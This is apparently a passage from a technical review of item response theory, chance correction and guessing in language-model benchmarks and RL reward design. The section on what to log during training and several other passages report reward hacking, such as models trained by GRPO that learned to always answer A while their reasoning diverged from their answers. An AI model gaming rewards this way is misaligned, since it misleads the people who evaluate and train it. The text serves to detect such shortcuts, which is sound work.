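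With language models, *c* may not measure guessing. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that it may instead reflect answer priors, prompt conventions, memorization or learned heuristics. Results from Dhar and colleagues support the warning. They fitted the item response model to school mathematics problems in 11 languages and checked whether ranking the items by *c* gave the same order in each language. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical order), the agreement was 0.41. These problems have no answer options, so *c* could not have measured lucky choices among them.

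The parameter is also hard to estimate, because only test-takers far below an item's difficulty reveal it. Suppose everyone who takes the item in the table has an ability between −1 and 2. A curve with no guessing, an *a* of 0.84 and a *b* of −0.69 matches the true curve to within 2 percentage points over that range. The curves differ clearly only at lower abilities. At −3, the true chance of success is 29%, but the curve without guessing gives 13%.

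Researchers handle this in different ways. Li, Tang and colleagues used results from more than 3,000 models but dropped the weakest ones because they made the fit unstable, even though weak models carry the most information about *c*. Land and Bikel fixed *c* at a half or a quarter while they estimated the models' abilities, then let it vary. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) tried both a single hand-set constant and separate constants for real and invented words in a yes-or-no vocabulary test.

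### Alternatives to a fixed guessing rate

Ability-based guessing replaces the constant *c* with a guessing success rate that rises with ability, because people who know more can rule out more options. Suppose someone of ability 0 knows half the answers and can narrow the rest down to two options. That person answers 75% of questions correctly, and 67% of those correct answers come from full knowledge, compared with 80% under a constant *c* of 0.25. But because knowledge and guessing skill rise together in this model, they are even harder to separate in the data.

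The nominal response model uses the option that the test-taker chose, instead of just recording whether it was correct. It gives each option *k* a slope $\alpha_k$ and an intercept $\gamma_k$:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\alpha_k\theta + \gamma_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j\theta + \gamma_j}}$$

Choosing A on the Moon item might indicate a middling student with a common misconception, while choosing D might indicate a very weak student. Number-right scoring treats the two errors alike. But in this model the weakest test-takers all choose the option with the lowest slope, so the model makes no allowance for lucky guesses. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (Ormerod, 2026) describes the multiple-choice model as a remedy, since it allows for guessing as the three-parameter model does. Ormerod trained a language model to reproduce the errors of students at different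 ability levels, then used its predictions to recover both kinds of curve and the difficulty of new items.

These refinements still cannot tell a lucky C from a known one, since both test-takers chose the same option.

Person-fit statistics compare a test-taker's whole record with what the fitted model predicts. Suppose two people of ability 0 each get three items right on a five-item test with *a* = 1 and difficulties from −2 to 2. If nobody guesses, getting the three easiest right is about 400 times as likely as getting the three hardest right. With a *c* of 0.25, it is about 95 times as likely. An examiner might investigate the person who got the three hardest right in either case, but the more a test allows guessing, the less such a record stands out. Leaked answers, wrong keys and uneven knowledge can also lead people to miss easy items and get hard ones right.

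Land and Bikel found such an anomaly among language models. They first identified items whose answer keys were probably wrong, then checked which models' answers matched those keys. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, matched 78% of them, compared with 38% for its peers. The benchmark may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests, but the responses alone are not enough to determine which.

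### IRT on language-model benchmarks

Most IRT work on language models aims to shorten tests, and much of it ignores guessing. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted a two-parameter model, which has no guessing parameter, to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, five of them multiple-choice. To test a new language model, their method updates the ability estimate after each answer and picks the remaining item that is most informative at that ability.

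They applied it to six models at many points during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. In one test, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that measures the same skill. With 100 items, predictions based on accuracy on randomly selected items were off by 16.9 ranks on average. Predictions based on ability estimates from random items were off by 10.6, and adaptive selection cut this to 8.7. Adaptive selection mainly made the scores steadier, reducing the variation between consecutive checkpoints from 17.8 to 6.1 on the researchers' scale. It also cut the number of mislabeled MMLU questions from 0.75 per hundred items to 0.01.

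Without a guessing parameter, a lucky guess on a hard item counts as much as a known answer to an easy item with the same discrimination. Adaptive selection reduces the problem by giving weak models easier items, so they have to guess less. In the earlier table, 80% of correct answers reflect knowledge when ability matches difficulty, compared with 35% when difficulty exceeds ability by two units.

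Several later projects also leave out *c*. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the adaptive method to safety tests with a two-parameter model. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses a two-parameter model and a version that gives each language model several abilities. By accounting for item length, it brought the average prediction error below 7% with fewer than 50,000 tokens, while random selection needed almost 400,000. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), however, includes *c* because language models that always answer score above zero by guessing.

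Li, Tang and colleagues compared the two choices directly. Their system, ATLAS, is also adaptive but stops once the ability estimate is precise enough. With the three-parameter model, it needed 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text. The table shows results under their strictest stopping rule. "Error" is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy on the full benchmark and the accuracy reconstructed from the short test:

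| Benchmark | Options | Items, with *c* | Items, without *c* | Error, with *c* | Error, without *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | varies | 48 | 61 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| ARC | mostly 4 | 89 | 135 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 41 | 81 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 70 | 198 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K | none | 70 | 100 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The model with *c* did worse than the model without it on WinoGrande, where a blind guess succeeds half the time and *c* should help most if it captures lucky guesses. The model without *c* used more items, but that was not the only reason it did better. Under a looser rule, it needed only 51 items and still had an error of 3.6 points. The parameter seems to help more by making the curve flexible than by measuring luck, and Li, Tang and colleagues call it a modeling choice that is not always needed.

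Dhar and colleagues found a clearer drawback when they fitted one-, two- and three-parameter models to the answers of 103 language models on a translated version of MMLU. They kept the more informative half of the items and checked whether these ranked the language models as the full set did. On language models held out from the fitting, the median rank correlation was 0.83 with the two-parameter model and 0.69 with the three-parameter model. The one-parameter (Rasch) model reached 1.00, which is surprisingly high for a half-length test. But the comparison was with raw accuracy, which includes lucky guesses, so a method that correctly discounted luck would also agree with it somewhat less. The sets were also small, with about 33 selected items each.

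IRT has been more convincing at finding bad items. Land and Bikel fitted a four-parameter model, which caps the probability of a correct answer below 1 even for very able test-takers, to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. For each item, they compared a fit in which the strongest models always match the answer key with one in which they never do. When the second fits better, the key is probably wrong. Of the 200 items this method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were mislabeled, according to reference labels from a strong language model. A wrong key in training data rewards errors, so this use of IRT applies directly to reward design.

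### Choosing training items

Published work that combines IRT with reinforcement learning from automatic checks seems to be sparse and recent. The closest example, *FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026), is a method for choosing questions. It estimates the policy's chance of solving each question from the policy's current level in 32 skills, minus the question's difficulty. The skill levels change quickly and the difficulties slowly. A scheduler then favors questions likely to produce both right and wrong answers in a GRPO group.

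They put this estimator into four existing selection methods and trained two small models on mathematics problems. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 1.3 to 2.9 points, with the same number of sampled answers.

The estimator has no guessing parameter, which is reasonable for open-ended mathematics problems but would misdirect a scheduler on multiple choice. Eight blind guesses among four options include both right and wrong answers 90% of the time, nearly as often as eight answers to a question the policy solves half the time (99%). The scheduler would therefore use much of its budget on questions where the policy is only guessing.

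A designer could fix the guessing parameter *c* at 1/*n* for questions with *n* options, and choose items by the estimated chance that the policy knows the answer, (*P* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *P* is its success rate. With four options, this estimate is 0 when the policy succeeds 25% of the time and 0.5 when it succeeds 62.5% of the time. Duncun and colleagues tested only mathematics, so it is still unclear whether this correction helps in practice.

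*RIDE* (2025) also fits IRT to answers from 35 language models on 2,000 questions. The project rewrites mathematics problems to make them harder and uses reinforcement learning for part of its training.

### Paying an ability estimate

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses an IRT estimate as the reward itself. Its tasks have no single correct answer, so a language model judges each response against a list of criteria. The usual reward adds up points for the criteria that a response meets. The paper instead treats the response as a test-taker and the criteria as items, and the reward is the quality estimate that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts. In one training run with each reward, the share of criteria met was 1.7 percentage points higher with the IRT reward, averaged over four test sets.

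This does not transfer to ordinary multiple choice, because each answer gets only one mark, right or wrong. An ability estimate based on that mark can take only two values, so in GRPO it works just like a reward of 1 or 0.

Multiplying the reward by an item's discrimination, or by the share of correct answers that reflect knowledge, also has no effect under standard GRPO. Every answer in a group responds to the same item, so the weight cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as a penalty does when the policy cannot abstain. The weight has an effect only if the designer applies it to the advantages after normalization or drops the division by the standard deviation.

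Even a weight that survives cannot identify which correct answers were lucky. For a policy of ability −2 on the item in the first table, each correct answer has a 35% chance of reflecting knowledge. Because this estimate is the same for every correct answer, a lucky guess and a sound answer both receive a reward of 0.35. This reduces the item's influence on training but still reinforces whatever reasoning preceded a lucky guess.

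### When training changes the items

IRT assumes that an item's difficulty, discrimination and *c* are the same for every test-taker. That assumption can fail even without training. Dhar and colleagues found that some items became harder or easier relative to others when translated.

A policy in training can break the assumption by learning to exploit the items. Suppose the policy of ability −2 trains on items like the one in the table, and C is the correct answer to 40% of them. It learns to answer C whenever it doesn't know the answer, which raises its success rate from 34% to 47%. An examiner who still assumes a *c* of 0.25 would conclude that its ability had risen from −2 to −0.87, although it had learned nothing about the subject.

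Duncun and colleagues let difficulties change only slowly because the ranking of questions by difficulty stayed fairly stable over hundreds of steps in their mathematics runs. The ranking may not stay stable when a shortcut works on only some of the items. Yazdani and colleagues update their item parameters after every training step, which made predictions of the next step's results slightly more accurate.

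Updating does not solve the problem of exploitation, though. If the policy starts to succeed on items where C is correct, the new fit can estimate those items as easier or the policy as more able. A designer can't tell which is true from one policy's results, and would need answers to the same items from models that never trained on them.

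## How can a designer check whether guessing pays?

A designer can find many of these flaws before training by calculating the reward for policies that use no knowledge of the subject. If any of these policies gets a higher reward than abstaining, the reward function favors guessing.

### Policies that know nothing

The test uses the planned items and the exact reward rule, including any points for format. The designer scores at least these policies:

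- one that picks a random letter
- one for each letter that always gives that letter
- one that picks the longest option
- a small model that sees only the options
- one that always abstains

If the reward does not allow abstention, the designer compares the scores with the 1/*n* floor instead.

The designer should first train the options-only model on similar items with the question stems removed, because a policy in reinforcement learning also learns from the answer key. The model should be small so that it has little prior knowledge.

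Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, used an even simpler policy that needs no model. It picks the option that was most often the correct answer in the training set. Medical answers often repeat, and 64.5% of the training questions shared their answer with at least one other. The policy got 28.1% of 3,842 test questions right, compared with 25.0% by chance, and would earn about 0.04 points per item under the classical penalty.

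This check matters more when the scoring rule is unusual. In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied Vietnam's school graduation examination, where some questions contain four true-or-false statements. A student earns 0.10 points for getting one statement right, 0.25 for two, 0.50 for three and 1 for all four. Tossing a coin for each statement earns 0.306 points on average, more than the 0.25 for a blind guess on a four-option item worth one point, even though the rule looks strict.

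The fixed pattern "true, true, false, false" beat coin tossing on 18 of 20 examinations and earned between 11% and 24% of all available marks. The researchers chose the pattern for each examination using the other examinations' keys. Using separate data matters because a designer who picks the most common letter and scores it on the same items will see a small gain that may not be real. Even if a program places the answers to 1,000 four-option items at random, the most common letter will be correct on about 26.6% of them, rather than 25%.

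### A worked case

Imagine 1,000 four-option items with 30% of the correct answers at B, 24% at A and 23% at each of C and D. The longest option is correct on 32% of the items. A small options-only model is right on 40%, in whatever order the options appear, which is close to the 39% that Chandak and colleagues measured on MMLU. The average rewards per item are:

| Policy | Number right | Classical penalty (1/3) | Penalty of 0.7 |
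|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter | 0.25 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Always A | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Always B | 0.30 | +0.07 | −0.19 |
| Always C or always D | 0.23 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
| Longest option | 0.32 | +0.09 | −0.16 |
| Options-only model | 0.40 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the classical penalty, the reward fails the test because the options-only model earns 0.20 points per item without seeing a question. Reshuffling the options brings the always-B policy down to 0 but leaves the options-only model at 0.20, because that model uses clues in the text of the options. By the break-even formula *m*/(1 − *m*), the model loses points only if the penalty exceeds 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. With 1,000 items, the model's 40% accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so a cautious designer would raise the penalty to about 0.76.

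The higher penalty also reduces what a policy gains from partial knowledge. Suppose a policy can identify the right answer on 300 of the items, rule out two wrong options on 200 and one on another 300, and rule out none on the remaining 200. Under the classical penalty, its informed guesses add an average of 100 points to the 300 from the answers it can identify. With a penalty of 0.7, a guess between two options still gains 0.15 points on average, but a guess among three loses 0.13, so abstaining is better there. The informed guesses that remain worthwhile add an average of 30 points instead of 100.

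Even a penalty of 0.7 may not be enough, because a policy that is allowed to abstain can choose to answer only the items where the clues are strong. Suppose the options-only model is confident on 300 items and gets 70% of those right, but only 27% of the rest. By answering just the 300, it would earn 147 points. The penalty would have to exceed 2.33 for those answers to lose points on average, and at that level even a guess between two options would lose points on average.

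Rewriting or dropping those 300 items is better. On the other 700, a penalty of about 0.38 is enough to stop this model from gaining. The designer should then repeat the test with a different options-only model, which may find other clues.

### What to log during training

A designer can't tell from the training reward whether a policy has learned the subject or a shortcut. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used GRPO to train models on 1,266 mathematics items whose correct answer was always A, then tested them on 135 items with shuffled options. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. When trained on shuffled items instead, the same model chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Some larger Qwen models kept their accuracy despite the biased training,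 so a designer can't assume either outcome.

In that experiment, the letters logged on the training items would have matched the answer key perfectly, so the checks below need a separate set of items, with a new random order each time.

**Letter frequencies.** On *N* items with randomly placed answers, the share of answers at a given letter has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{N}}$$

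if the policy has no preference. That is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 items. When checking all four letters at once, a reasonable alarm level is 2.5 standard errors, or 3.4 points, which gives a false alarm in about one check out of twenty. Only one answer per item should count. If 1,000 answers come from 125 items with eight attempts each, the standard error can be as large as 3.9 points.

Counting letters among the wrong answers is more sensitive than counting them among all answers. A policy that solves 90% of the items and answers C on the rest gives C on 32.5% of all items, but every one of its wrong answers is C. The designer should also undo the shuffle and count which distractors the policy chose. Wrong answers concentrated on one distractor suggest a misconception or a misleading clue in the text. An even spread is consistent with guessing, but *Determining the degree of randomness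 in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) warns that such a spread does not prove guessing.

A designer can compare accuracy across positions of the correct answer. Learning the subject should raise accuracy at every position, while a growing preference for C raises it where the answer is C and may lower it elsewhere. With 250 items per position and an accuracy of about 60%, the difference between two positions has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a gap of a few points could be chance.

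**Answers that change on reordering.** If a policy either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the share of its choices that change between two random orderings of the options equals its error rate. For example, a policy that knows 60% of the answers to four-option items gets 70% right and changes 30% of its choices. If far fewer choices change, many of its errors are stable and come from something other than blind guessing. Errors and changes fall together when the policy learns, but if only the changes fall, it may have adopted a fixed rule such as picking the longest option. Goliakova and colleagues count an answer as unstable if any of the tested orderings changes it, so their rates are higher and can't be compared with the error rate in this way.

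**Abstention by difficulty.** The designer can group the items by how often a fixed earlier model solves them, then compare abstention rates across the groups. A policy that is learning when to abstain does so mainly on hard items, and its accuracy on the items it answers should be above the threshold set by the penalty (41% for a penalty of 0.7). If abstention rises equally in every group, the policy is not distinguishing easy items from hard ones and may be moving toward abstaining on every item.

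A sharp drop in response length can mean that the policy has begun to state its answer letter first, as Zhang and colleagues' medical model did. That model's responses later grew longer again while it was still exploiting the reward, so a recovery in length does not mean the shortcut is gone.

Short responses can also be accurate. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models trained to predict diagnoses from health records. Models trained only by reinforcement learning wrote much shorter explanations than models that had first learned from written reasoning, but were slightly more accurate on two of the four diseases (averaging accuracy on patients with the disease and accuracy on patients without it). A sudden drop in length is a reason to read some responses, but not by itself evidence of guessing.

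A designer can also check the final choice against the question and against the reasoning. For the first check, Mantha paired each question with another question's options, and accuracy fell to chance, as it should. If a policy still picks the option marked correct more often than chance after the swap, it is using clues in the options.

Mishra and colleagues looked for responses whose reasoning reached the correct answer but whose final letter was wrong. A language model acting as judge found this mismatch in 66% of responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on items whose correct answer was always A, and in 6% after training on shuffled items. A stricter check, which required the correct final number to appear in the reasoning, found it in 19% and 0%, respectively. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but both measures show that the model had not simply lost its ability to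 calculate.

The designer should run these checks on other subjects too. Mishra and colleagues tried to repair their biased models with 200 more training steps on shuffled items. Afterwards, two of the three runs of the smaller Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of 50 MMLU questions.

### Correcting scores for chance

The simplest correction puts blind guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

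If the policy answers every item, its chance-corrected accuracy equals its average formula score. This correction makes results comparable across formats. For example, an accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.56 with ten.

*None of the Others* (2025) calls this measure Cohen's kappa and uses it to compare exams with three and four options. The usual form of kappa, which *SyntaxBench* (2026) applies to yes-or-no tasks, estimates chance from the answers themselves:

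$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_j \pi_j c_j$$

Here $p_o$ is the accuracy, $\pi_j$ is the share of the policy's answers that are letter *j*, and $c_j$ is the share of items whose correct answer is *j*. If C is correct on 40% of four-option items, a policy that always answers C scores 0.20 on the simple correction but 0 on kappa. Kappa does not correct for clues in the text. On a balanced key, a model that sees only the options, uses all letters equally and is right 40% of the time has a kappa of 0.20.

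The health-record study shows why kappa is useful. In one task, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters sorted patients into three classes for a clinical trial. Its balanced accuracy was 33.3%, and its scores for the separate classes were consistent with putting nearly everyone in the same class. Its kappa was 0.02 on a scale where perfect agreement is 100.

### What leaderboards and guides do

The best-known example of chance correction is the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models that Hugging Face used to run. According to Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the leaderboard applied the simple correction and multiplied by 100, so 60% on GPQA became 46.67. Tasks without answer options had a baseline of 0. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* now describes the ranking in the past tense, and results for official benchmarks appear on each model's page.

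Counting below-chance scores as 0 gives guessers a small bonus because bad luck no longer offsets good luck. On 100 four-option items, a blind guesser would average about 2.3 points instead of 0.

Wrong baselines can matter more. The leaderboard treated every MMLU-Pro question as having ten options, but ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that only 83% do and the others have three to nine. The true chance level is therefore between 10.2% and 14.0%, and a blind guesser could score up to 4.4 points. The leaderboard also assumed five options for every puzzle in a set of logic puzzles that have two to five, as its staff confirmed to recojt in *Normalization for MuSR object placement*. A blind guesser would then average 37.5 points on the two-option puzzles. A designer can correct the baseline by averaging 1/*n* over the actual items, where *n* is the number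 of options in each.

The correction for chance is still used elsewhere. nanochat's *chat eval*, from the documentation of a project that trains small chat models, subtracts a 25% baseline for ARC and MMLU and none for tasks where the model writes its own answer. *Best Practice* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, covers multiple-choice tests. It recommends that evaluators report uncertainty and state how they combined several attempts, but it leaves out how to interpret results. Evaluators who follow it still have to choose their own correction for chance.

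### The best of many guessers

A single random guesser is too weak a comparison when a developer tries many prompts or checkpoints and reports the best one. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, compare the best of *t* results with the expected score of the best of *t* random guessers:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right]$$

*F*(*k*) is the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* of the *N* items right. With 100 two-option items and ten tries, the baseline rises from 50% to 57.5%. With 1,000 items, reaching 57.5% would take more than 10,000 tries.

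In tests of six language models on 16 tasks, with up to 200 prompts, the best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255, it did not beat the best random guesser when there were as many guessers as prompts.

The same formula applies when a designer picks the best of several checkpoints. For 20 checkpoints tested on 200 four-option items, the baseline is about 31%. This baseline is cautious because successive checkpoints tend to make similar choices, so their best score by luck alone would usually be somewhat lower.

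### Why pass@*k* misleads

Researchers often measure what a model can solve at all with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. For a policy that guesses at random among four options, it gives:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@*k* | 25% | 68% | 90% | 99% |

A policy that always solves 80% of the items and always fails the rest scores 80% at every *k*, so at 16 attempts it ranks below the random guesser. Training that replaces guessing with knowledge could therefore look as if it reduced ability.

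Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, found the same problem on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts, an untrained model eventually got every question right. They propose Cover@*τ*, the share of items that a model gets right in at least a fraction *τ* of its attempts, and prove that pass@*k* is a weighted average of it:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

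At *k* = 16, 99% of the weight is on success rates below 25%, the rate of a blind guesser on four options.

Cover@*τ* removes most random guessing. With 16 attempts and a threshold of one half, a random guesser passes 2.7% of four-option items. But a policy that always answers A passes every item whose answer is at A, so the designer needs to shuffle the options for each attempt. Even with shuffling, a policy that chooses by a fixed rule about the wording would still pass the items where that rule picks the correct option.

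The choice of measure can change a training decision. The health-record study used a stricter version of pass@12 that requires repeated success, because guessing at random among three classes would pass the ordinary version 99% of the time. A small Llama model passed the stricter version on 42% of patients in one class but only 3% and 0% in the other two, which suggested that it needed worked examples before reinforcement learning. When trained without them, it almost never correctly identified patients in one of the two weak classes.

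Other researchers avoid the problem by changing the data or checking the reasoning. *ProxyThinker* (2025) removed all multiple-choice questions before computing pass@*k*, which left 114 problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) kept pass@*k* but checked some of the reasoning by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if a language model also judges its reasoning correct. This can exclude lucky guesses on multiple-choice items too, if the judge recognizes the flawed reasoning.
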